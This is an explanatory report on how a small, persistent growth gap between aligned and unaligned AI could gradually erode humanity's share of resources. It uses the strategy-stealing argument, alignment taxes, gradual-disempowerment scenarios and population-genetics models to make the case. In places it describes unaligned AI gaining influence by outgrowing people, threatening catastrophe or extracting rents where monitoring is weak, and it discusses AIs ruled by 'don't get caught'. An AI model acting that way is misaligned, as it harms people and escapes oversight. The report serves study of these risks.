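# How small growth-rate gaps between aligned and unaligned AI compound into loss of resource share

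## Why would a small difference in growth matter?

AI alignment is research that tries to make AI systems act as the people they work for intend. Alignment could fail gradually, as well as through the sudden events that discussions often picture, such as a system seizing control from its operators. Some AI systems might serve human interests while others do not. If both kinds earn money and spend it on more hardware, and the second kind grows slightly faster, the systems that serve people would still have more each year than the year before, but their share of the total would shrink, even if no system attacked anyone. Because each year's growth builds on the last, a difference too small to notice in one year can become large over many.

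In this report, AI is aligned if its gains stay at the disposal of the humans it serves, and unaligned if they go to ends those humans would not endorse. A side's resource share is its fraction of all the capital, computing hardware, energy and money that the two sides hold. The growth gap is the unaligned side's growth rate minus the aligned side's, in percentage points per year.

### The strategy-stealing argument

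In *The strategy-stealing assumption*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2019) gave a well-known reason to think that a small unaligned minority would stay small. In his example, humans hold 99% of resources and unaligned AI holds 1%, so the humans could split into 99 groups that each have as much as the AI. If every group can gain influence as effectively as the AI does, each of the hundred parties should expect about 1% of the influence over the long-run future, and humans together should end up with about 99%.

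Christiano took the argument from Jessica Taylor, who proves a version of it in *Strategies for Coalitions in Unit-Sum Games*. In a unit-sum game, each player picks an action and receives a nonnegative share, and the shares add up to one. The game is symmetric if the players are interchangeable, so that two players who swap actions also swap shares. Taylor shows that in a symmetric unit-sum game, a coalition that knows how the others will play and has at least (k − 1)/k of the players, for any whole number k above 1, can secure at least (k − 1)/k of the expected shares.

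In the proof for k = 100, the large coalition splits into 99 groups, each the size of the opposing one, and each group independently draws its actions from the same probability distribution that the opponents use. By symmetry, every group then has the same expected share as the opponents. A hundred equal shares cannot add up to more than one, so the opponents can expect at most 1/100 and the coalition can expect the rest. Taylor points out that this is difficult to apply outside the game because the best way to gather resources depends on one's circumstances. The majority would have to copy the opponents' method of turning circumstances into a plan, and it is not obvious how anyone could infer that method from a rival's behaviour.

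The result would carry over to the real world under what Christiano calls the strategy-stealing assumption. It holds that for any strategy an unaligned AI might use to gain influence over the long-run future, a similarly sized group of humans has a counterpart that wins them about as much flexible influence. Influence is flexible if its holders can decide later what to use it for, which matters because people do not yet know what they want in the long run. The name comes from game theory, where a player "steals" a strategy by using it in the opponent's place. The assumption looks reasonable for simply accumulating resources because, as Christiano observes, an aligned AI can do just what an unaligned one does and have the money go into a different bank account.

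This only works if the same investment yields the same return whoever makes it. Taylor's game is played once, so symmetry there means that a given action earns any player the same share. In an economy that runs for decades, aligned groups' resources must also grow as fast as unaligned groups' resources. Ninety-nine groups that each start level with the AI, know everything it knows and copy its every move will still fall behind if they use slightly more resources on each move.

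Suppose that the 99 aligned holdings grow at 9% a year and the single unaligned one at 10%. The aligned share falls from 99% to about 98.99% after one year and 97.5% after a century. Each year multiplies the ratio of unaligned to aligned resources by 1.10/1.09, or roughly 1.009, so if the rates never change, the two sides have equal resources after about 503 years, even though the aligned side is by then vastly richer than when it started. The rates are invented, and few people would plan around a date five centuries away, but the example separates each side's starting resources from how fast it can add to them, which the 99% argument conflates.

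Christiano does not think the assumption is strictly true, and his essay lists eleven ways it could fail. The first is that alignment itself could fail. If people can build capable AI but cannot align it, only the unaligned side can use the strategy "build a very capable AI". The list also includes threats. An AI that does not depend on living things could threaten to release a plague, and a minority could threaten to destroy the world unless it gets an even split. Another possibility is that the AI devotes more of its resources to long-run influence than people do. If it devoted all of them and people devoted a tenth of theirs, Christiano would not be very surprised to see the AI end up with 10% of the influence instead of 1%. He regards this as a one-time advantage that does not change the basic dynamics. Overall, he considers strategy-stealing a good enough approximation to act on while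 studying its possible failures, and he adds that a majority can also stop a minority instead of imitating it.

How good the approximation is depends on the kind of error it contains. An advantage that shifts the split once, from 99 to 1 to something like 90 to 10, leaves humans with most of the future. An advantage that recurs every year can keep shrinking the human share without limit, even if it is far smaller in any single year. In the discussion under Christiano's essay, Wei Dai argued that aligned AI may have a lasting disadvantage of this kind, because an AI that defers to its users inherits their mistakes and so may do worse than an unaligned AI that plans far ahead for itself. Christiano replied that users who saw others gathering more useful resources would want their own AI to do the same. That reply covers cases where people can tell which resources are useful and can pursue them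 in the same way. Dai's counterexample was a chess player who knows that the opposing machine is taking up better positions but can't stop it without letting another machine choose every move.

### What alignment costs

People may be able to build aligned AI, but only with worse performance, or more money or time, than unaligned AI would need. Any such disadvantage is called an alignment tax. Jan Leike, who led alignment research at OpenAI, sorted these taxes into three kinds in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*.

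A performance tax is the ability a model loses on some task because of alignment. Leike proposes measuring it in computation. If the aligned model needs T% more computing at the time of use to match the unaligned one, the tax is T%. A model that must always generate two answers and keep the better one has a tax of 100%. Development taxes cover researchers' time, payments for human feedback and computing for training. For InstructGPT, the version of the language model GPT-3 that OpenAI trained to follow instructions, Leike's rough guess was 5 to 20% of GPT-3's own development cost. The time-to-deployment tax is the delay between having a raw model and having one aligned well enough to release. It was about nine months for GPT-3 and later fell to about three because the team could reuse its code and data.

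Leike thought that even a 10% performance tax might be prohibitive in a competitive market, because customers who rent access to a model can easily switch suppliers. His example was OpenAI's image generator DALL·E 2, which launched with cautious safeguards that interfered with some legitimate uses. Its rivals Stable Diffusion and Midjourney launched with fewer safeguards and spread more widely, though Leike conceded that the products also differed in other ways.

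These three kinds of tax affect the resource share only to the extent that they slow the rate at which the aligned side turns resources into more resources, and a one-time slowdown has a very different effect from a recurring one. The tax also leaves out the unaligned side's disadvantages. An unaligned AI may have to conceal what it is doing. It may lose customers who want a system that follows instructions, and it relies on complicated infrastructure that, as Christiano notes, could be a liability of its own. The change in share depends on the net difference in growth once both sides' disadvantages are counted, and nobody has established even which side that difference favors.

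Some of Leike's own evidence points toward a negative tax, meaning that alignment is a benefit. Human raters significantly preferred the answers of a small InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) to those of the raw GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters and was given a few examples in its prompt. Raw models are awkward to use because they aren't trained to be helpful. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) includes the same possibility in a mathematical model of AI lineages that replicate. In an ordinary generation, alignment reduces an instance's replication but also earns it extra rewards from humans. Whether the aligned instance leaves more or fewer copies than a self-directed one depends on which effect is larger.

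Published measurements also disagree, and so do surveys of them. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) defines the safety tax as an inevitable sacrifice of general performance. It cites an experiment on a reasoning model in which better safety went with larger losses elsewhere, and reports that the known remedies still leave a slight drawback. Another survey, *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), argues that the literature is a reason to measure safety and usefulness together but doesn't justify assuming that a loss is unavoidable.

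Whether a buyer sees an alignment tax or a gain can depend on which ability the buyer needs. *Flexible Realignment of Language Models* (2025) increased the strength of alignment in two small open models and tested the effects. On school mathematics problems, the score fell from 57.0 to 54.7 for the Llama model and from 82.2 to 65.5 for the Qwen model. On a test of truthfulness, the scores rose from 54.3 to 61.1 and from 56.4 to 61.1, respectively. On general knowledge, one model gained slightly and the other lost about two points. These models had 7 and 8 billion parameters, far fewer than the largest systems, and test scores do not measure economic growth.

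A definition of the safety tax can also hide improvements. *SAVeR²* (2026), which presents a training method meant to make reasoning models safer without weakening them, defines the tax as the drop in reasoning performance relative to the original model and sets it to zero if there is no drop. That suits the paper's aim, but an improvement matters as much to the growth gap as a loss of the same size, and this measure records every improvement as zero.

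### The case that competition favours the less constrained

Other writers expect the aligned side to be slower based on general arguments rather than benchmarks. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Dan Hendrycks (2023) starts from the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection: individuals vary, later ones resemble earlier ones, and some variants spread faster than others. AI systems will probably meet all three, since firms adapt them to different jobs, build new versions on old ones and drop those that sell poorly. An AI under the rule "never break the law" has fewer options than one under the rule "don't get caught", which can do everything the first can and sometimes something more profitable. So even if some developers build AIs that are altruistic toward humans, Hendrycks expects less altruistic ones to outcompete them. He already sees this trend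 in the shift from chess programs whose rules people could inspect to neural networks that perform better but that their own makers understand less well.

More options lead to faster growth as long as nobody reacts to them, but customers, insurers and courts do react, and an agent known to cheat when it can may find fewer partners. Hendrycks accepts that the environment can change which behavior succeeds. His remedies include carefully designing AIs' motivations, constraining their actions, and building institutions that reward cooperation. His argument implies that unaligned AIs would grow faster under weak institutions, but it doesn't estimate how much faster.

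Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, reach a similar conclusion without assuming that AIs seek power. In their account, the economy serves people largely because it depends on them as workers and consumers. In the United States, labour receives around 60% of GDP, and consumer spending makes up around 70%. As AI takes over the work, firms that keep strict human oversight fall behind those that hand decisions to machines, and may eventually be unable to compete. Kulveit and colleagues argue that aligning each AI system with its designers' intentions would not be enough to prevent this, because competitive pressure acts on firms, states and cultures as well as on machines.

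"Gradual Disempowerment" distinguishes two outcomes. Under relative disempowerment, people stay wealthy, and may even grow wealthier, but lose influence over the economy. Under absolute disempowerment, they struggle to meet basic needs, for instance because AI systems outbid them for land and energy. The example of 9% against 10% growth describes relative disempowerment. It would be hard to notice partly because the usual statistics would show prosperity throughout.

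*Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI assistants in practice, suggests that the competition would begin earlier, between people working alone and teams of people with AI. If the teams are more productive but their output drifts away from the values of their human members, work can become less aligned before any autonomous AI competes with anyone. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects to gradual scenarios in general because they assume uninterrupted progress in AI. This objection is especially strong against a scenario based on compounding, since an interruption that changes who is growing faster can change the result as well as delay it.

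The loss could therefore be trivial even if Hendrycks and Kulveit et al. are right about the direction. It could also become nearly total even if the yearly error is as small as Christiano says. The outcome depends on whether the gap recurs or causes a one-time loss, how large it is relative to the growth rate, how many times the economy doubles before the gap closes, and how strongly imitation, ownership, law or bad luck for the faster side counteract it.

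## How does a growth gap turn into a loss of share?

Suppose that both sides reinvest what they earn. The unaligned side's resources grow at a rate g and the aligned side's at g − δ, where δ (delta) is the growth gap. Under continuous compounding, in which every gain starts earning further gains at once, resources that grow at a rate r for t years end up e^(rt) times as large, where e is about 2.718. If the two sides start with A₀ and U₀, then:

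aligned resources after t years = A₀ × e^((g − δ)t)

unaligned resources after t years = U₀ × e^(gt)

Dividing aligned by unaligned resources gives the odds. The factor e^(gt) appears on both sides of the division and cancels, which leaves:

odds after t years = starting odds × e^(−δt)

The aligned share is odds / (1 + odds), so odds of 99 to 1 mean a share of 99%.

Because g cancels, only the gap matters. An aligned side that grows at 2% while its rival grows at 3% loses share exactly as fast as one that grows at 29% while its rival grows at 30%. In both cases the natural logarithm of the odds falls by δ every year, so the odds follow a straight line on a logarithmic scale.

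Biologists derive the same result for competing organisms. *Spatial competition constrains resistance to targeted cancer therapy* derives it for two lines of cells, if both grow exponentially and do not interact. Chevin (2010), in *On measuring selection in experimental evolution*, derives it for a mutant and the ordinary "wild type" of a species. Both papers call the difference in growth rates a selection coefficient.

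The earlier example of 9% and 10% growth took 503 years to reach equality, but the formula gives 460 years for a one-point gap, because the example compounds yearly and the formula compounds continuously. Yearly growth of 9% and 10% is equivalent to continuous growth of 8.62% and 9.53%, so the continuous gap is only 0.91 points. With yearly compounding, the time also depends a little on the overall growth rate. A one-point gap takes 466 years to bring a 99% share down to half if the rates are 1% and 2%, and 595 years if they are 29% and 30%. The rates below are continuous unless they describe a yearly multiplication.

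### The gap and the relative gap

The relative gap, τ (tau), is the growth gap divided by the unaligned side's growth rate, or δ/g. A gap of one percentage point is half of the unaligned side's growth rate if that rate is 2% a year, and a hundredth if it is 100% a year. The aligned share after any given number of years is the same in both cases.

Faster economic growth speeds up the loss of share if alignment reduces the growth rate by a fixed proportion, but not if the reduction is a fixed number of percentage points. Suppose that alignment always reduces the growth rate by a tenth, so that τ is 0.1. If the unaligned side grows at 3% a year, the gap is 0.3 points and an aligned share of 99% takes about 1,530 years to fall to half. If it grows at 30% a year, the gap is 3 points and the same fall takes about 153 years. The phrase "10% more slowly" is therefore ambiguous, because it could describe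 a proportional gap or a gap in percentage points, and the two readings can give very different dates.

Chevin found this confusion throughout experimental biology. Many researchers reported the ratio of two growth rates as a measure of selection, although the difference determines how quickly one type replaces the other. For a given difference, the ratio wrongly suggests that replacement is faster in slow-growing populations. Six of the nine articles he compared gave the ratios but not the wild type's growth rate, so readers could not work out the speed of selection.

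### From 99% to 1%

If the aligned side starts with a 99% share and grows one point a year slower than the unaligned side, then after a century the odds are 99 × e^(−1), or 36.4, and its share is 36.4/37.4, or about 97%. The table continues the calculation. Its last column shows the aligned side's resources as a multiple of what it started with, if it grows at 2% a year and the unaligned side at 3%.

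| Years | Odds | Aligned share | Aligned resources |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99 | 99% | 1 |
| 100 | 36.4 | 97% | 7.4 |
| 200 | 13.4 | 93% | 55 |
| 300 | 4.9 | 83% | 403 |
| 460 | 1.0 | 50% | 9,900 |
| 600 | 0.25 | 20% | 163,000 |
| 919 | 0.01 | 1% | 96 million |

The aligned side's share follows a downward S-shaped (logistic) curve. It barely moves at first, then drops steeply, then flattens out near zero. Each year it falls by about δ × share × (1 − share). With a one-point gap, that is about 0.01 percentage points a year at a share of 99% and 0.25 points at 50%. The decline starts slowly because the unaligned side is so small that its faster growth adds little to its share in a year, and it ends slowly because the aligned side has little share left to lose.

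Early losses are therefore misleading. The aligned share falls by 1.7 points in the first century, and a straight-line projection from that loss would have the two sides equal after about 2,900 years rather than 460. The unaligned share is a better warning sign because it more than doubles over the same century, from 1% to 2.7%. The logarithm of the odds is better still because it falls by the same amount each year. Even so, the shares change by only a hundredth of a percentage point in the first year, which is probably far smaller than the error in any estimate of who controls the world's capital and computing hardware. People might have to infer the gap from the two sides' growth rates long before they could see it in the shares.

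A share takes exactly as long to fall from 99% to 50% as from 50% to 1%, because the odds shrink by a factor of 99 in both cases. In the first they start at 99 and fall to 1, and in the second they start at 1 and fall to 1/99. Either fall takes the natural logarithm of 99, about 4.6, divided by the growth gap, which gives 460 years for a gap of 1 percentage point, 92 years for 5 points and 46 years for 10 points.

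A larger starting share delays the decline by less than one might expect. At a one-point gap, a side that starts with 90% falls to half after 220 years, one that starts with 99% after 460, and one that starts with 99.9% after 691. Each tenfold increase in the starting ratio of its share to the other side's adds 230 years. Doubling the gap halves all of these times.

When the gap in growth rates is large, a party can lose almost all of its share within a few years. *A Rough Perspective on Strategy Stealing* gives the example of an investor with $100 who accidentally hands half of it to a rival firm. The investor doubles their money every year and the rival triples theirs. After one year the investor has 40% of the combined wealth. After ten years the investor has $51,200 and the rival has about $2.95 million, so the investor's share is 1.7%. Even if the investor had started with 99% of the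 money, the rival would have caught up in a little over eleven years. If the rates never change, the party with the highest growth rate eventually holds almost everything.

### Getting richer while losing share

The investor in that example is about a thousand times richer after ten years than at the start. In the table, too, the aligned side owns almost ten thousand times its starting resources when its share reaches 50%, and it is still getting richer when its share reaches 1%. The slower side's holdings shrink only if the gap exceeds the faster side's growth rate, so that g − δ is negative. (Nobody should take a 96-million-fold increase as a forecast, since growth would presumably meet some physical limit first.)

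For many purposes, the absolute amount of wealth matters more than the share. A person who wants food, medicine or a warm house is better off with 1% of an enormous economy than with 99% of a small one, as long as the other side's wealth doesn't make those things more expensive. *What can the principal agent literature tell us about AI* includes a comment from Christiano comparing the rise of AI to the rise of China, which he thinks makes Americans richer in absolute terms unless it leads to conflict. He says AI would probably still increase humans' absolute wealth, but he is concerned that people also care about their "fraction of influence over the future".

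The essay, written in collaboration with Tom Davidson, expresses some uncertainty about why a side's share of resources should matter more than its total. It suggests that influence may be zero-sum and resources finite. Suppose the two sides bid for a fixed amount of land and each spends the same proportion of its wealth. The aligned side then gets 99% of the land at the start, half of it after 460 years and 1% after 919, however rich it has become. The same reasoning applies to energy, if its supply cannot grow, and to military strength, which is only useful relative to an opponent's.

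Share would matter even more if the sides were dividing something up permanently. *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), by the research organisation Forethought, considers a race for resources in space. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, so whoever controlled the solar system would dominate economically. Forethought is unsure whether a country with 60% of world output could seize over 90% of those resources or only about its proportional part. If the larger side could take a disproportionate part, a side whose share slipped from 55% to 45% shortly before the race could lose far more than ten points. If each side took about its proportional part, the race would preserve the existing split.

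The harm from a falling share therefore depends on what people want resources for. If they mostly want to live well, they could lose nearly all their share with little harm, provided they keep secure access to what they need. If they want to decide what happens to the land, energy and matter that nobody has used yet, each percentage point of share they lose means that someone else decides what happens to roughly another one percent of those resources.

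### More than two parties

Real competition would involve many kinds of AI. The replicator equation extends the calculation to any number of types. For a type i with share x and growth rate f, the rate of change of its share is:

rate of change of xᵢ = xᵢ × (fᵢ − average growth rate)

The average weights each type's growth rate by its current share. A type gains share when it grows faster than the average and loses share when it grows more slowly. With only two types, the equation gives the S-shaped curve above. According to *Reconciling ecology and evolutionary game theory or "When not to think cooperation"* (2025), the equation became the standard tool of evolutionary game theory, in which a type's growth rate can depend on how common the other types are. The statistician and geneticist R. A. Fisher had earlier proposed an equation of the same form for constant growth rates.

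If each type of AI grows at a constant rate, the average growth rate keeps rising, because the fast growers make up more and more of the total. A type can therefore gain share at first and lose it later. Suppose that closely supervised aligned AI starts with 60% of resources and grows at 2% a year, lightly supervised aligned AI starts with 39% and grows at 3%, and unaligned AI starts with 1% and grows at 4%. The average growth rate is initially 2.41%, so the lightly supervised systems gain share. Their share peaks at about 72% after 205 years, when the average reaches 3%, and then declines. After 500 years they hold 21%, unaligned AI holds 79% and the closely supervised systems hold about 0.2%.

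The example also shows that the gap between two sides can change even if each system's growth rate stays the same. Aligned AI as a whole initially grows 1.6 points more slowly than unaligned AI. If that gap persisted, the aligned share would fall to half after 286 years. It takes 370 years because the gap narrows toward one point as lightly supervised systems come to dominate the aligned side. By then, the most closely supervised systems have nearly disappeared from it.

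### When the formula fails

The two-sided formula is exact only if the gap stays constant, both sides keep what they own, no resources pass between them, and chance plays no part. None of these conditions is likely to hold for centuries, and either side can benefit when one fails.

The gap could close as growth runs into limits. Chevin simulated two types of organism that multiply by 1.08 and 1.09 per generation when uncrowded. If the environment can support equally many of either type, the faster type loses its advantage as the population approaches that limit, and the shares stabilize. But if the environment can support more of the faster type, in the right proportion, the slower type keeps losing share at the same rate even after total growth has slowed. In an economy that ran short of land or energy, the aligned side's share could likewise stabilize or keep falling, depending on whether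 the unaligned side also got more out of each unit of the scarce resource.

The growth gap could also depend on each side's size. Forethought considers economies in which output pays for AI and robots, which produce more output, so growth accelerates. In its simplified model, a separate economy's growth rate is proportional to its output, so the larger economy pulls ahead without attacking anyone. An aligned side with 99% of resources would grow 99 times as fast as its rival. If alignment halved its growth rate, it would still grow almost 50 times as fast, and its share would rise. This advantage largely disappears if the two sides trade freely, because growth then depends on their combined economy. Forethought presents the argument as tentative and notes that most economists don't expect advanced AI to accelerate growth significantly.

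Shares also change when the two sides save at different rates. An owner's wealth grows at the return on their investments times the fraction of that return they reinvest. If both sides earn 10% but the aligned side spends a tenth of its earnings on things people enjoy, its wealth grows at 9%. The unaligned side may also want to buy things. *A Rough Perspective on Strategy Stealing* points out that if an AI spent its 10% of all power on making paperclips, humanity would lose that 10% and no more, since paperclips don't produce further power. The unaligned side has a lasting growth advantage only if its AI keeps reinvesting.

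In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, the economist Philip Trammell explains why the people who save most and earn the highest returns don't already own nearly everything. Because machines need workers, building more machines lowers what each one earns and raises wages, which limits capital owners' share of total income. Once robots and AI can replace workers, this limit disappears. If everyone then had the same saving rate, return and tax rate, and suffered no shocks to their wealth, inequality would settle at a high but stable level. If some people persistently saved more or earned higher returns, approximately everything would eventually belong to the wealthy families who saved most and invested for the long run. Trammell is writing about human owners, but his argument implies that a constant gap in growth rates describes a fully automated economy better than today's.

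It is a strong assumption that each side's holdings will stay secure in a contest that might last for generations. Governments can tax the faster side, courts can confiscate its assets, and either side can use force. Forethought sets aside the possibility that other countries would use military force to stop one from pulling ahead. A majority that noticed its share slipping would have the most power to intervene early, but it would also have the least reason to worry then, because losses along an S-shaped curve start slowly.

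Exchange between the sides can matter more than the growth gap itself. *What can the principal agent literature tell us about AI* describes how AI systems might become rich through agency rents, the extra payments a worker can extract because an employer cannot fully monitor the work. If aligned owners hold a 99% share and lose just 0.1% of their resources each year in rents to the unaligned AI they employ, their share falls by about a tenth of a percentage point in the first year, ten times the loss from a one-point growth gap. That transfer equals almost 10% of everything the unaligned side owns. The essay adds that rents could be small if AI systems compete for work, because an employer could choose the one that demands least. Exchange can also help the slower side, for instance if it copies the faster side's technology or owns some of its stock.

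Chance affects the outcome even when the average gap is constant. A war or a wasteful heir can destroy a fortune, and Trammell describes such shocks as resetting the clock on inequality. He suggests AI could make them rarer by making the world more stable or by giving people more control over the wealth they leave behind. A small gap would then have much longer to compound without interruption.

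## What does population genetics show about tiny advantages?

Population genetics is the mathematical study of how inherited types become more or less common. Since the 1920s, researchers have studied what happens to a type that multiplies slightly faster than its rivals. They measure its proportional reproductive advantage per generation with the selection coefficient, s. If s is 1%, the faster type leaves 101 offspring for every 100 that an equal number of rivals leave. A type reaches fixation when every member of the population belongs to it.

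In an asexual population, where each offspring copies a single parent, the ratio of the faster-growing type to the slower one is multiplied by 1 + s each generation. The natural logarithm of that ratio (the log-odds) therefore rises by ln(1 + s) each generation, which is almost exactly s when s is small. The log-odds of resources change in the same way, by the growth gap each year.

Suppose one individual in a million belongs to a type with an s of 1%. Its log-odds start at −13.8 and rise by 0.00995 per generation, so it makes up half the population after about 1,390 generations. Its share stays below 1% for the first 927 generations, so an observer who couldn't detect shares that small would miss the type for two-thirds of the time it takes to reach half.

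### Two measured cases

Most mammals lose much of their ability to digest lactose, the sugar in milk, after they stop nursing. Many European adults keep it because of a change to one letter of their DNA. Ancient DNA shows that this variant was very rare or absent among the early farmers of central Europe, according to *The Origins of Lactase Persistence in Europe* (Itan, Powell and colleagues, 2009). *Ancient DNA Analysis Reveals High Frequency of European Lactase Persistence Allele* estimates that 72% of people in medieval Germany could digest lactose as adults, about the same share as today, and dates the rise to between 3000 BC and AD 1200.

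One copy of the variant is enough to digest milk, so if people mate at random, 72% of them can digest it when the variant makes up about 47% of gene copies. To rise from 1% to 47% over the period's roughly 145 generations of 29 years, the variant's log-odds must increase by 0.031 per generation, which is an advantage of roughly 3%. If the variant started at 0.1%, the advantage would have to be 4.7%.

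Published estimates of s vary more than twentyfold. *Distinguishing between Selective Sweeps from Standing Variation and from a De Novo* analysed the genomes of modern Finns and estimated s at 2.5%, with a range of 0.3% to 19%, in contrast to an earlier estimate of 9% to 19%. *Impact of Selection and Demography on the Diffusion of Lactase Persistence* simulated the spread of farming across Europe and obtained averages of 0.8% to 1.8%. In its best-fitting scenario, farming populations themselves moved, which explains part of the variant's distribution without any reproductive advantage. Chance alone could not explain how common the variant is in north-western Europe, so the existence of an advantage is much better supported than any estimate of its size.

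In the second case, researchers tracked a new lineage of the virus that causes COVID-19, later named Alpha, as it spread through England in late 2020. In *Estimated transmissibility and impact of SARS-CoV-2 lineage B.1.1.7 in England*, Davies, Abbott and colleagues (2021) analysed more than 150,000 viral genomes from across the United Kingdom. They fitted regressions to each lineage's share over time, which amounts to estimating the slope of the log-odds. Alpha's growth rate was 0.104 per day higher than that of the previously dominant lineage. A lineage with that advantage goes from 1% of infections to half in 44 days.

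If each infection takes 5.5 days on average to cause the next, that gap means an Alpha case infected 77% more people than a case of the older lineage. Different data and models gave increases of 43% to 90%. Davies and colleagues also checked whether Alpha had started in places where people mixed more, but phone-location data and contact surveys showed no substantial difference. They estimated advantages of 55% in Denmark, 74% in Switzerland and 59% in the United States.

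Volz and colleagues reached a similar result in *Assessing transmissibility of SARS-CoV-2 lineage B.1.1.7 in England* (2021). One of Alpha's mutations made some routine tests miss a viral gene called S, so laboratories could count likely Alpha cases without sequencing. The team found that these counts closely matched the genetic data, and estimated Alpha's advantage at 50% to 100%. By the end of March 2021, Alpha caused about 95% of new infections in England.

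### Why most advantageous mutants die out

The smooth curve describes types that already have many members. A new mutation starts in one individual, which may die without offspring for reasons unrelated to the mutation. Drift is the geneticists' term for such random changes in a type's share. *Fixation Probabilities of Mutant Alleles in an Ecological Context* calculates that a single mutant with a small advantage has about a 37% chance of disappearing in the first generation. By the end of the second, more than half of such lineages have disappeared.

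In 1927, the biologist J. B. S. Haldane worked out how many survive in the long run. Suppose that each carrier leaves a random number of offspring with an average of 1 + s, and that this number follows a Poisson distribution, the standard one for counts of independent events. A lineage dies out only if the lineages of all its offspring do. If P is the chance of survival, this means that:

1 − P = e^(−(1 + s)P)

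When s is small, the solution is close to P = 2s, so an advantage of 1% gives a single mutant about a 2% chance of survival. *Establishment and equilibrium levels of deleterious mutations in large populations* tested this rule by simulating a population of 250,000, with 200,000 runs for each value of s. The results were close to 2s for small advantages and fell below it for larger ones.

The factor of 2 depends on how individuals reproduce. *Haldane’s formula in Cannings models* gives the chance in general as 2s divided by the variance in the number of offspring, so luck matters more when a few individuals produce most of the next generation. The chance is about 4s for bacteria that split in two, according to *Evidence for positive selection on Mycobacterium tuberculosis within patients*. It is only about s in the body tissue model in *Should tissue structure suppress or amplify selection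 to minimize cancer risk?*, where one cell's offspring displaces another cell.

In 1962, the geneticist Motoo Kimura derived a formula that includes the size of the population and the type's starting share. For an asexual population of N individuals in which a type starts with a share p:

chance of fixation = (1 − e^(−2Nsp)) / (1 − e^(−2Ns))

For a single mutant, p is 1/N, which gives the version of the formula that *Module-Selection Balance in the Evolution of Modular Organisms* uses in its simulations. The table applies this version to a mutant with a 1% advantage. The last column shows the chance for a mutant with no advantage, which is always 1/N.

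| Population (N) | N × s | Chance with a 1% advantage | Chance with no advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 10.9% | 10% |
| 100 | 1 | 2.3% | 1% |
| 1,000 | 10 | 2.0% | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 100 | 2.0% | 0.01% |

The advantage barely changes the mutant's chance of fixation in a population of 10, but it makes fixation about 200 times as likely in a population of 10,000. The product N × s matters because selection and drift work at different speeds. Selection takes on the order of 1/s generations to change a type's share substantially, and drift takes on the order of N. Selection outweighs drift only if 1/s is much smaller than N, which means N × s must be well above one.

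The same formula shows that a slower type can take over by luck in a small population, but is very unlikely to in a large one. A single mutant with a 1% disadvantage has about a 9% chance of taking over a population of 10, and about a one in 24 billion chance in a population of 1,000.

A single new AI agent that grows slightly faster than the rest may therefore die out by chance, but if such agents keep appearing, at least one will probably establish itself. If each has an independent 2% chance of doing so, the chance that at least one of 100 succeeds is about 87%.

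Haldane's rule also assumes a constant population size. In a growing economy, a newcomer is much more likely to survive. If every agent leaves 1.5 copies on average, a single agent's lineage survives about 58% of the time, and a 1% advantage raises that only to 59%. The advantage then has little effect on whether the newcomer survives, but it still determines how the survivors' shares change later.

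A type with growth advantage s is largely safe from drift once it has many more than 1/s members. With a 1% advantage and a constant population, about 230 independent individuals have a 99% chance that at least one lineage survives. With a 0.01% advantage, it takes about 23,000. *Fixation probability of a beneficial mutation conferring decreased generation time* also describes how drift can easily eliminate a type while it is rare, but a formula that ignores chance predicts its rise well once it is common.

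A side that already holds 1% of the world's resources is very unlikely to be eliminated by chance if its holdings consist of thousands of systems that succeed or fail separately. For 10,000 such systems with a 1% growth advantage, the chance of losing every lineage is about e^(−200), which is effectively zero. If one company held the same share of resources, a single bankruptcy could wipe it out. The number of independent holdings therefore matters as well as the share, and Kimura's formula does not cover shocks that hit a whole lineage at once.

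### Individuals, generations and rivals

Biologists can usually say what counts as an individual, but this is harder for AI. Thousands of copies of one model may share the same flaw, so counting them as separate individuals would greatly underestimate the role of luck. Types are also less permanent than in genetics, since a developer can retrain a model or a company can replace the one it uses. The unaligned share can therefore shrink because systems change type, even if unaligned systems were growing faster.

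The assumed length of a generation affects the selection coefficient but not the speed of replacement. Davies and colleagues' estimate of a 77% advantage for Alpha assumes 5.5 days between infections. With the 4.7 days that another research group used, the same daily growth gap would imply a 63% advantage, but Alpha would still have replaced its rivals on the same dates. Resources have no natural generation, so measuring the growth gap per year avoids the problem.

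A shorter generation time becomes a disadvantage when a population shrinks. Davies and colleagues tested the hypothesis that Alpha infected no more people per case than other variants but infected them sooner. Such a variant would grow faster while cases were rising. Under strict restrictions, when each case caused less than one new case, it would decline faster and lose share. The hypothesis fitted the data poorly, but it has an economic counterpart. If the unaligned side's only advantage were reinvesting profits sooner, this could become a disadvantage during a long period in which both sides made losses.

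A type with an advantage can also lose to another type with a larger one. In an asexual population, useful mutations that arise in different lineages cannot combine, so the lineages compete, which biologists call clonal interference. B.1.177, Alpha's main predecessor in England, was an example. *Estimating SARS-CoV-2 variant fitness and the impact of interventions in England* estimates that it was 14% more transmissible than earlier lineages. Its share relative to them rose for four months, but then Alpha, 51% more transmissible still, overtook it. A projection of B.1.177's early growth would have wrongly predicted that it would take over.

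Clonal interference could help the aligned side. If useful inventions arise in proportion to resources, a side with 99% of resources makes 99 of every 100. An invention that added two percentage points to the aligned side's growth rate would more than offset a one-point disadvantage, as long as the unaligned side could not use it too. But in a long contest the smaller, unaligned side would also make some inventions, and a two-point gain there would widen the gap from one point to three.

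### When the advantage changes

The assumption that s stays constant is the weakest one in most applications of the formula. Itan and colleagues note that digesting lactose is unlikely to help anyone without fresh milk. The advantage also varied among people who kept herds. *Why and when was lactase persistence selected for?* reports that over the past 3,000 years the variant averaged 31% in Europe but only 6% in Central Asia, where herding peoples seem to have adapted through their culture and possibly their gut bacteria. They may have obtained much of the benefit of milk without the variant.

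The advantage seems to have faded in Europe too. Colbran, Terhorst and Mathieson (2026), in *Global patterns of natural selection inferred using ancient DNA*, tracked gene variants through ancient and modern populations while allowing for migration and mixing. They found that selection for the lactase variant was strong until about 100 generations ago, then declined toward the present.

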